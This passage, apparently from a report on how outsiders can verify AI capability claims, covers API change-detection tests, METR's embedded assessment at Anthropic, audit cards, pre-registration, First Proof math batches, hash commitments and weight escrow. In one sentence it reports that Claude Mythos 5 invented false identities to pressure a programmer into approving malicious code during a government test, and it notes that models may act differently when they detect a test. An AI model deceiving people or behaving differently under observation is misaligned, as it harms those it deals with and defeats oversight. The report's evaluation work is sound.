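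The restored Fable 5 was not the same system, because Anthropic had changed the filters that users get with the model. The weights were probably the same, since a weaker model would be expected to lose points on most kinds of work, and this one kept its scores on APEX-Agents and on building software. But Anthropic's announcement describes new safeguards without stating that the weights were unchanged, and outsiders could not inspect the weights. The Japanese article *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2* makes a similar distinction for Opus 4.8. According to its interpretation of Anthropic's documentation, the weights are fixed for each model identifier, but the software that delivers the answers can change.

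### Comparing saved answers

Outsiders can also look for a change without scoring answers as right or wrong. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, but each appears with a characteristic frequency. If somebody saved enough answers from the old service, a statistical test can compare them with new ones.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind. They compare two answers token by token and count the positions at which they match. Averaging this similarity over many pairs of answers to the same prompt gives a measure of distance:

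*D* = *S*(old, old) + *S*(new, new) − 2 × *S*(old, new).

Here *S*(old, old) is the average similarity between two old answers, and *S*(old, new) is the average between an old answer and a new one. If the two sets come from the same model, *D* should be close to zero.

Suppose a tester asked a model ten times to pick either 3 or 7, and it chose 7 seven times. After a suspension, it chooses 7 four times out of ten. Two old answers match in 53% of pairs, two new ones in 47%, and an old and a new one in 46%, so *D* = 0.53 + 0.47 − 0.92 = 0.08. To find out whether that is unusually large, the tester shuffles all twenty answers into two random groups of ten many times and recalculates *D*. It is at least this large in 37% of the shuffles, so the answers are no evidence of a change. If the tester had saved 100 answers and collected 100 new ones in the same proportions, fewer than one shuffle in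 ten thousand would produce a difference this large.

Gao and colleagues used longer answers, with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Their test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that somebody had compressed a model or added a hidden watermark to its text. It always detected a switch to a different model, except between some closely related models in Meta's Llama family. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, spending less than a dollar on each, and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had released. The test doesn't measure quality, so those 11 weren't necessarily worse.

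Newer methods need fewer words. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from one-token answers, because language models asked for a random number each tend to pick particular ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) searches for prompts whose answers change greatly after even a tiny change to the model. Repeating only those prompts detects changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of comparable methods. However, somebody has to find the prompts and record the answers while the original model is still running.

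Partial substitution is much harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested this by mixing a second model's answers into those of the original. When the second model supplied 20% of the answers, Gao and colleagues' test flagged a substitution about as often as it would have if there had been none. Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' tests of Fable 5, so a test on the mixed answers could easily have missed the substitution. A tester with the logs could set aside the rerouted answers and compare the rest.

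False alarms are also possible. The same paper found that services running the same model differed widely because their software processed it differently. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a service's behaviour can vary even when its provider considers the model unchanged. Proving which weights produced an answer requires other evidence, such as signed statements from secure hardware.

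In the last hour before the suspension, Willison's script happened to collect the kind of data such a test needs, repeated replies to one prompt. The last two replies were slightly different greetings, so a single reply from July could not have shown whether anything had changed. A few dozen replies to "hi" would also be a poor sample of the model's behavior. Companies that tested Fable 5 in June had far more material, and if they kept the transcripts, they could have sent the same prompts again in July.

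## Outside witnesses with access to the system

The companies that tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 can still report what they asked it and how it answered. They were outside witnesses, meaning people or organizations independent of the developer that observe or run a test and may report on it. A witness can supply facts that a video or a file of saved answers usually lacks, such as which version ran, who chose the tasks, what help people gave and how many attempts failed. The best evidence about o3-preview comes from ARC Prize because it ran the tests itself.

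The number of failures is especially useful. Suppose Larkfield lets an accountant watch Ledger prepare 20 tax returns, and 17 are correct. The 95% lower bound on Ledger's success rate for returns of that kind is then about 66%. A film of one correct return would support a much lower bound. Readers could still use the accountant's figure after Larkfield retired Ledger, as long as they had reason to trust it.

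That trust depends on how Larkfield and the accountant arranged the test. If Larkfield picked the receipts, it may have practised on them. If its engineers ran the software while the accountant watched a screen, someone in another room may have been correcting the totals. The officials at Kasparov's 1997 match had a similar problem, since they could not see what happened at the computer. The accountant might detect this from the full logs, if allowed to read them. An accountant who depends on Larkfield's fee, or hopes for another invitation, has a reason to be lenient. Larkfield may also insist on approving the write-up before publication, or on cutting the three failures, and readers can't tell that anything is missing unless Larkfield lets the accountant say so.

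### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%. The same day, in a footnote to a revised version of the benchmark paper, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support. According to a forum post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role, and most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

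Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before the November launch but received only in time for the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI concedes that it should have been more systematic and open about this.

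The late disclosure was unfair to the mathematicians, but OpenAI's access to the solutions matters more for the score. A developer that has a test's answers can train a model on them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to do this. Outsiders can't confirm that OpenAI kept the agreement, though nobody has shown otherwise. Such an agreement might also leave a developer free to test several versions of a model on the problems and announce the best score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set.

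OpenAI gets the questions but not the solutions for the 50 holdout problems. A model that had memorised solutions would do better on the other 250, so a much lower holdout score would be a warning. With so few holdout problems, a smaller gap could be due to chance. If a model scored 25% on the 250, its holdout score would have to be roughly 13 points lower before chance became an unlikely explanation, even if both sets were equally hard. OpenAI could also, in principle, pay mathematicians to solve the 50.

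Epoch AI's later conduct is some evidence of its independence. In April 2025 it published a score of about 10% for the released o3, less than half of what OpenAI, its sponsor, had announced for the earlier version. An evaluator afraid of losing OpenAI's money would have had good reason to withhold that result.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had much deeper access to Anthropic in autumn 2026, when it studied whether the company was improving its models faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Outsiders could not answer these questions well from released models because Anthropic's newest models and its records of how it built them were inside the company.

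According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received. The list includes measurements from both main stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

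METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement uses an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Measurement since October 2025 | Speed relative to the earlier period |
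| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when the analysis includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. A reader could accept every figure in the table and still doubt that progress had doubled.

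METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though it calls this guess substantially uncertain. By that estimate, if the rate had exactly doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR was much more confident in ruling out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause.

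Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

Readers still can't examine most of the evidence that persuaded METR. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

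The reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how Anthropic trains its models would be valuable to its competitors. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might therefore have drawn a different conclusion from it, and for now nobody outside the two organisations can find out. METR also publicly disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

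In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

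### What a developer may cut

METR has worked with Anthropic under varying terms, as three publications from the autumn of 2026 show. On 1 September, METR (2026) published the summary of a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assesses the company's argument about the danger from models that act against their developers' intentions. The acceleration assessment followed in November.

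| Publication | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-release test, September | Review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

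Anthropic had the most power over the October review and removed nothing from it. A reader therefore can't tell from the terms alone how much is missing, because that also depends on how sensitive the subject is. A veto is still worse than a right to redact, because METR can mark a gap in a published report, but the public might never hear of a report that Anthropic had vetoed. If companies blocked unfavourable reviews, the published ones would look better than the full set.

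Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

### Testing a model before its release

The September test shows how little an evaluator may see of a model before its release. Anthropic gave METR ten working days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, including the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR ran a few tests of its own. In one, the model had to carry out open-ended research and write a report. Another was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

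METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR directly observed only its own tests. It could judge whether the benchmark scores looked plausible and what they implied, but readers still depend on Anthropic for the scores themselves.

Governments also test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does not need a developer's money but does need its cooperation to reach an unreleased model. The institute's tests can reveal behaviour that no company would choose to demonstrate. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said that during one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. A model may also behave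 differently when it detects signs of a test, so even a careful witness can be misled.

### Audit cards

A later reader can judge a test only if the evaluator describes the arrangements behind it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of disclosures, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. An audit card covers six topics: who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators should also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

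Staufer and colleagues then graded 20 published evaluations of advanced models, some by developers and some by outsiders. Each report scored 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for minimal information and 2 for full information. The grades measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment. Only three reports, all from developers, scored above 0 on selection and payment, even though outside evaluators had the most to gain from proving their independence.

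The UK institute's reports on pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, published in late 2024, were better than most. They got full marks for explaining what the institute tested, why it chose its methods and what limits those methods had. They got 1 for access and 0 for selection and payment. The government funds the institute, but readers would still want to know whether the developers could edit the text.

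METR's acceleration assessment provides much more of this information.

| Topic on an audit card | What METR disclosed about the assessment |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluators | METR staff, equal to about 2.5 full-time people |
| Subject | Whether Anthropic's progress has accelerated, and how much AI contributed |
| Method | Analysis of internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Access | Eleven weeks; Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence and dropped one planned check |
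| Selection and payment | Anthropic invited METR and supplied free tokens but no payment; one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic |
| Review | A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work |

METR would probably score well on the two topics that other reports neglected most. Readers can learn from a complete card that Anthropic removed key data, but without that data they still can't check METR's conclusions.

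### Levels of assurance

Disclosure also differs from assurance, the confidence that an audit can justify. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make audits easier to compare. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper also calls for deep access, expert and independent auditors, and procedures that others can trace.

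METR had unusually deep access, but its assessment lasted eleven weeks and relied heavily on data from Anthropic. A company that wanted to mislead METR could have withheld a poor result or altered a table. There is no sign that Anthropic did either, but the assessment is still closer to the lower end of the scale because METR did not have continuous access and could not independently confirm everything it received.

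The ten-day test of Mythos 5.1 would rank even lower on the scale. A reader who knew only that METR had "evaluated" both subjects might give the two results equal weight. A published assurance level would make that mistake less likely.

### Whether the witness is independent

SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot be a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, it is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

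Money is not the main problem. METR is funded by donations, and its *Updates* record that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could lose access to Anthropic without going bankrupt. *Frontier AI Auditing* has an appendix on the risks of letting the audited company pay, and METR avoids the most direct of these by refusing payment.

METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with the company's February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But METR relied partly on evidence that emerged after the report, and called Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. It also found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Anthropic still gave METR deeper access three months later.

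That is only one case, and METR warns that criticising redactions could affect its future access. The point about authority has no good answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but an AI company can send its evaluators away, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. This is a serious weakness if METR is supposed to enforce a safety commitment. It matters less for a capability claim, because a company that sends its witness away loses the evidence it wanted.

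### Secrecy, staff and timing

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity, doubts that expert judgement can replace public evidence. Cotra argues that the science of measuring whether AI systems might escape human control is too young for auditors simply to "verify" a company's claims. There are no settled methods, so other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it.

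Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It prefers to show such material to evaluators, who then publish their reasoning and whatever evidence they can. METR has to guard what it learns, and METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing. Attackers did steal one of METR's access keys in 2026, but the key was for public models and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

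These precautions protect the developer but don't help the reader. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the unredacted assessment, which would at least add a second set of readers. Secrecy about how a company trains its models is easier to justify than secrecy about ordinary capability claims, because a witness can publish the tasks and the numbers of attempts and successes without revealing anything about training.

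Qualified witnesses are also scarce. METR's assessment of two related questions at one company took about 27 person-weeks. Anthropic says it also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would help, but some would have to learn the work first.

Findings from a short visit can soon be out of date. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but the assessment covered only one month. METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared in November. Continuous access, as provided at the highest assurance level, would shorten such delays.

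An old snapshot may be exactly what someone needs to check a claim about a withdrawn system, provided the witness recorded the model's identifier, the date, the settings and the scaffold.

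## Protocols and predictions fixed in advance

If a developer decides what counts as success after seeing the results, the reported figure can mislead readers even when an outside witness describes the test accurately. Pre-registration guards against this by having the developer or the witness publish the tasks, the number of trials, the scoring and the stopping rule before anyone runs the test. Readers can then compare the results with the plan, even after the system can no longer be tested.

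The lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a template for capability claims: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, complete some research tasks, with some success rate and at some level of quality. According to the lecture, most of the public argument is about which version of this sentence is true. A protocol replaces each "some" with specifics before the test begins.

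If the rules for counting successes aren't fixed in advance, the same results can give different success rates, as in OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which counts by problem instead of by paper, reports that OpenAI gave its model 4,000 open problems and listed 372 as solved. OpenAI claims complete solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. The success rate is about 9% counting every listed problem and about 6% counting only complete solutions. Outsiders could check both figures if OpenAI had published the list of 4,000 problems before the run, with a rule for counting special cases.

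*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, fixed its list of problems before testing began. Bloom chose 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Five AI systems each had $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, without human help. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems. OpenAI's 9% came from a different model, with different problems and a different budget, so the two results don't contradict each other, but it is much clearer what the 3% measures.

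### A protocol for sixty phone calls

Suppose Larkfield also sells a voice agent called Chime and claims it can book appointments by phone. Larkfield and an independent tester could publish the following protocol before the first call.

| What to fix | Rule for the test | Dispute it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | Chime 2.3 with the settings that customers get, unchanged until the last call | Whether Larkfield tested a better version than it sells |
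| Tasks | Once Larkfield has frozen the software, the tester draws 60 businesses at random from a public list of 900, and a service and time window for each | Whether Larkfield chose easy businesses or practised on them |
| Warning | Nobody tells the businesses beforehand, but each call opens by disclosing that it is automated and recorded | Whether the businesses were playing along |
| Trials | One call per business, with one redial if nobody answers; a second unanswered call counts as a failure | Whether unsuccessful calls disappeared |
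| Limits | Ten minutes and $1 of computing per call | Whether Larkfield spent more than a customer would |
| Human help | None; the tester monitors every connection to the call, and any human input makes it a failure | Whether a person took over |
| Scoring | The business confirms the right name, service and time to the tester the next day; the tester then cancels the booking | Whether a pleasant conversation without a booking counts |
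| Stopping rule | The test ends after 60 calls, whatever the score | Whether Larkfield stopped while it was ahead |
| Publication | The tester publishes all 60 results within 30 days and keeps the unedited audio; Larkfield has no veto | Whether anyone cut the recordings or buried a bad result |

This protocol would have answered most of the questions people asked about Google's Duplex calls, and its rule on human help would have exposed Presto's off-site workers on the first order. If Chime booked 48 of the 60 appointments, the 95% interval for its success rate would be roughly 68% to 88%. That range applies to the businesses on the list, so readers couldn't use a success rate for salons in one city to judge how Chime handles hospital switchboards.

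The stopping rule can matter as much as the scoring. Suppose Chime's true success rate is 70% of calls, and Larkfield wants to advertise at least 85%. A single test of 20 calls has an 11% chance of producing the 17 or more bookings Larkfield needs. If Larkfield runs three batches of 20 calls and publishes only the best one, the chance rises to 29%, even though every published call is genuine.

Some disputes would remain. If a business refuses to talk to a machine, the protocol above counts that as a failure, although Larkfield could reasonably object that the software did nothing wrong. It would have to object before the test, when neither side knows whom the rule will help. Larkfield could also rehearse in private and register a test only once it expected to pass, which is harmless if Chime has become good at booking appointments. But it would be a problem if Larkfield registered five tests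 with five testers and advertised only one.

### What registration has done in medicine and psychology

Large heart disease trials funded by one US government institute found benefits less often once researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 of these trials, which tested treatments and supplements. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when registration was required, two (8%) did. Registration is a plausible cause of the drop, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and ordinary care may also have improved enough to make new treatments look less useful.

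Psychology has a stricter arrangement, the registered report, in which a journal accepts a study before the researchers collect the data. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Researchers may prefer registered reports for ideas they are unsure of, which would explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

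Registering a plan does little if nobody compares it with the published paper. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) made this comparison for 147 properly registered medical trials and found that 31% had published a different main outcome from the one they registered. An AI developer could also change its main outcome, so the protocol for Chime leaves publication to the tester.

### First Proof's first batch

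First Proof, a series of tests in research mathematics, began without most of these rules and added them after a dispute. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. The eleven mathematicians had solved each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less and had kept the answers off the internet. They encrypted the answers on 5 February, invited everyone to try AI systems on the questions, and released the answers on 13 February. Encryption kept the answers from the AI systems and let the mathematicians show later that they had not changed the answers after seeing the systems' output.

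Keeping the answers secret was difficult. One author had already posted a short sketch of a proof of question 1 on his homepage, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro cited it as if it were a detailed proof. In the group's own trials, with one attempt per prompt, public models gave essentially correct answers to questions 9 and 10. The answer to question 10 was more efficient than the solution by the question's author, though she then found the main idea of the model's answer in an earlier paper.

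OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better with their own systems. The table draws on OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026).

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | An unreleased model, still in training | Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini 3 Deep Think |
| Problems probably solved | 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 |
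| Doubts | OpenAI withdrew its claim to have solved problem 2 | Experts disagreed about problem 8 |
| Human help | Hints about which strategies to retry, requests to clarify proofs after expert feedback, choice of the best attempt | None, according to the company |

First Proof did not grade these attempts, so the counts are based on expert opinions reported by the two companies. If the counts are right, the two systems together solved eight of the ten problems.

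OpenAI was open about the human help its model received and called the work "a fast sprint". Its researcher James Lee also explained that the model kept changing. An early version solved problems 9 and 10, a later one solved problem 6, and another solved problem 4 two days after that. So it is unclear whether any single version could have solved all five problems.

The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* was unfair to OpenAI in calling the human prompting "rule-breaking". The mathematicians wanted to learn what AI could do without an expert's help, but their paper didn't forbid help. It asked participants to "ideally" share complete transcripts, and the organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a guest post on Silicon Reckoner, one of the problem contributors describes some entries as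 a mixture of AI and human work. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some solutions almost impossible to check and sometimes could not tell how much guidance the AI had received.

### First Proof with fixed rules

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran every test themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Each system received ten new problems at once on a fresh rented computer and had 24 hours to answer, with no further human input. Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. The organisers had committed in advance to publishing the solutions, referee reports, logs, code and costs.

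The problem setters also wrote down beforehand how novel and difficult each problem was. Richard Schwartz, for example, had adapted problem 2 from his own solution to a question about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, and wrote that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof. Without his statement, people could have presented this result as the solution of a 50-year-old problem or dismissed it as trivial.

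A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Scientific American reports that some answers were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain. By this standard, at least one system solved each of seven problems.

The third batch followed in October, with proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight. The organisers also introduced negative marks, so that a wrong answer would score lower than no answer. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct.

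| System | Solved in June | Solved in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's model alone (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra) | 5 | 7 |
| ProofCouncil, a scaffold by academics using several companies' models | 6 | 9 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | – |
| Princeton Momus | 1 | – |
| MerLean | – | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | – | 3 |
| Humanize, using the open-weight model Kimi K3 | – | 0 |

Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems, so its 3 reflects caution as well as ability.

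One entry in the table shows how a small gap in a protocol can change a score. In June, ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept reporting errors until its time ran out. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem came from a separate retry and passed. The organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved the problem too. In a press release about the October results, First Proof (2026) wrote that ProofCouncil had solved two more problems than before, which implies seven in June, not the six that passed. A rule about server errors, set in May, would have settled whether ProofCouncil's June score was six or seven.

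The comparison between batches is also rough, because the problems and the marking had changed and ten problems are too few to be precise. Even if the ten were a random sample of such problems, seven correct answers would give a 95% interval from about 35% to 93%. The fall in cost is clearer. A run with OpenAI's model alone cost $117 in June and $36 in October.

These records will remain useful after the models are gone. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) links to the prompt, code, logs and referee reports, so a reader in 2030 could look up what GPT-6 Astra answered and what the referees thought of it. The problems themselves can't be reused for the same test. *Continual Graph Memory* also describes a run of another system, Ansatz, on the October problems. A second language model graded the run by comparing its results with the published answers, without reviewing the proofs, which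 is a much weaker test than blind refereeing.

First Proof accepts only models that the public can use, because the organisers want to inform mathematicians and the public about systems that are, in principle, available to them. This rule would have excluded the unreleased model that OpenAI used in February, even though claims about unreleased models are the ones that most need an outside check.

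### Sealing a file with a hash

First Proof sealed its answers by encrypting them, and the Ramanujan Machine (2026) project did the same for some of the formulas in a challenge that July. A hash commitment can similarly seal an answer with a single line of text. A hash function turns any file into a short code of fixed length. With the common function SHA-256, "hello" gives a code that begins 2cf24dba, and "hello world" gives one that begins b94d27b9. The same file always gives the same code, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its code or to find two different files with the same code.

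Suppose Larkfield wants to predict Ledger's score on a future tax test without revealing the prediction yet.

1. Larkfield writes a file containing the sentence "Ledger will score 74%."
2. It generates a long random string and adds it to the file.
3. It calculates the hash of the two together.
4. It publishes the hash somewhere that records the date and that it can't alter, such as a newspaper.
5. After the test, it publishes the sentence and the random string.
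6. Anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one in the newspaper.

The random string keeps the prediction secret. Without it, a competitor could write out the sentence with every whole percentage from 0 to 100, hash all 101 versions in a fraction of a second, and see which one matched. A random 128-bit string gives each sentence about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible versions, too many to try.

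If the two hashes match, the file existed by the date in the newspaper and nobody has changed it since. Larkfield could have sealed its logs, its test questions or the unedited audio of a phone call in the same way. IBM could have sealed Deep Blue's printouts on the evening of each game without showing them to Kasparov. A matching hash doesn't show that the file's contents were true, because someone can also hash a false log.

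Larkfield could also easily cheat by sealing all 101 possible predictions, each with its own random string, and revealing only the correct one once the result is known. For ten yes-or-no predictions, 1,024 sealed files would cover every combination. The revealed file would match its hash, and the forecast would look very accurate to the public.

The remedy is a public register that lists every commitment under the name of whoever made it. Larkfield would have to open all of its commitments by a stated date, and readers would treat an unopened one as a failed prediction. Someone who saw 101 entries for one tax test would know that the successful one was weak evidence. The register works only if Larkfield names it before the test, because otherwise Larkfield could make other commitments elsewhere and point to those instead.

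### The Claude Mythos Preview ledger

Anthropic has used hashes on a large scale to record software flaws. When it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, but without them outsiders had to take most of the claim on trust. Anthropic therefore maintains a public ledger with a hash of the details of each finding it has reported or plans to report to the software's maintainers (Anthropic, 2026).

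| As of 2 November 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |
| Hashes in the ledger | 7,349 |

Anthropic reveals what a finding is about only when the private disclosure period ends. Its page lists 95 public records in CVE, the standard catalogue of software flaws. Some findings have two records, and seven more findings appear only in GitHub's catalogue, so the public can identify 98 separate findings, about 1.3% of the ledger. Anthropic does not report how many hashes it has opened or how many have been recalculated by outsiders, so the number independently checked against the ledger is unknown.

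The public catalogues and the outside firms' reviews are better evidence than the hashes that the flaws are real. The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that percentage may not hold for the other 31,590, because Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings. The hashes protect against later changes, so Anthropic can't discover a flaw next year, or read about someone else's, and claim that Claude had found it by November.

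The ledger partly closes the loophole described above, because a withdrawn commitment stays on the list, marked as withdrawn. But the ledger includes only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it can't show how often Claude raises a false alarm.

Anthropic takes each "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider therefore needs a copy of the ledger saved at the time to prove a date. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing a hash of the underlying data with every dated version of the page, and the 2 November version was the fortieth.

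Readers also cannot use the ledger to credit a particular model. Its totals combine findings from Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and opening a hash reveals a flaw but does not prove which model found it or how much people helped.

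## Keeping the system for later checks: escrowed weights and proof of which model ran

Anthropic's ledger of hashes can't show which model found a software flaw. But if the model still exists, someone can give it the same software and see what it finds. Weight escrow would keep this possible after the developer retires the system. The developer would deposit the model's weights, and everything else needed to run them, with a third party under agreed rules for later testing.

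### What the agreement has to settle

Software companies have used escrow for decades. If a hospital depends on a small company's scheduling program and worries that the company will go bankrupt, the company can give a copy of the source code to an escrow agent. The contract lists the events that release the code to the hospital, such as bankruptcy or a failure to maintain the program. Careful customers also pay the agent to check that the program can be built from the deposit, because a missing file is much easier to replace while the company still has its programmers.

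Escrow for testing would differ in one important way. The holder would never release the weights to a customer, only the results of tests.

Suppose Larkfield sells a coding agent called Mason and reports that it completed 140 of 200 software maintenance tasks. The weights alone would not be enough to check this. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a report from the British security think tank RUSI, points out that one model can underpin many systems with different data, interfaces and safety filters. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes an experiment by Lewis in which changing only the scaffold raised the number of programming tasks an agent solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. In the paper's own tests of coding agents, the same job on the same model cost $0.08 a run with one scaffold and $1.86 with another, at list prices.

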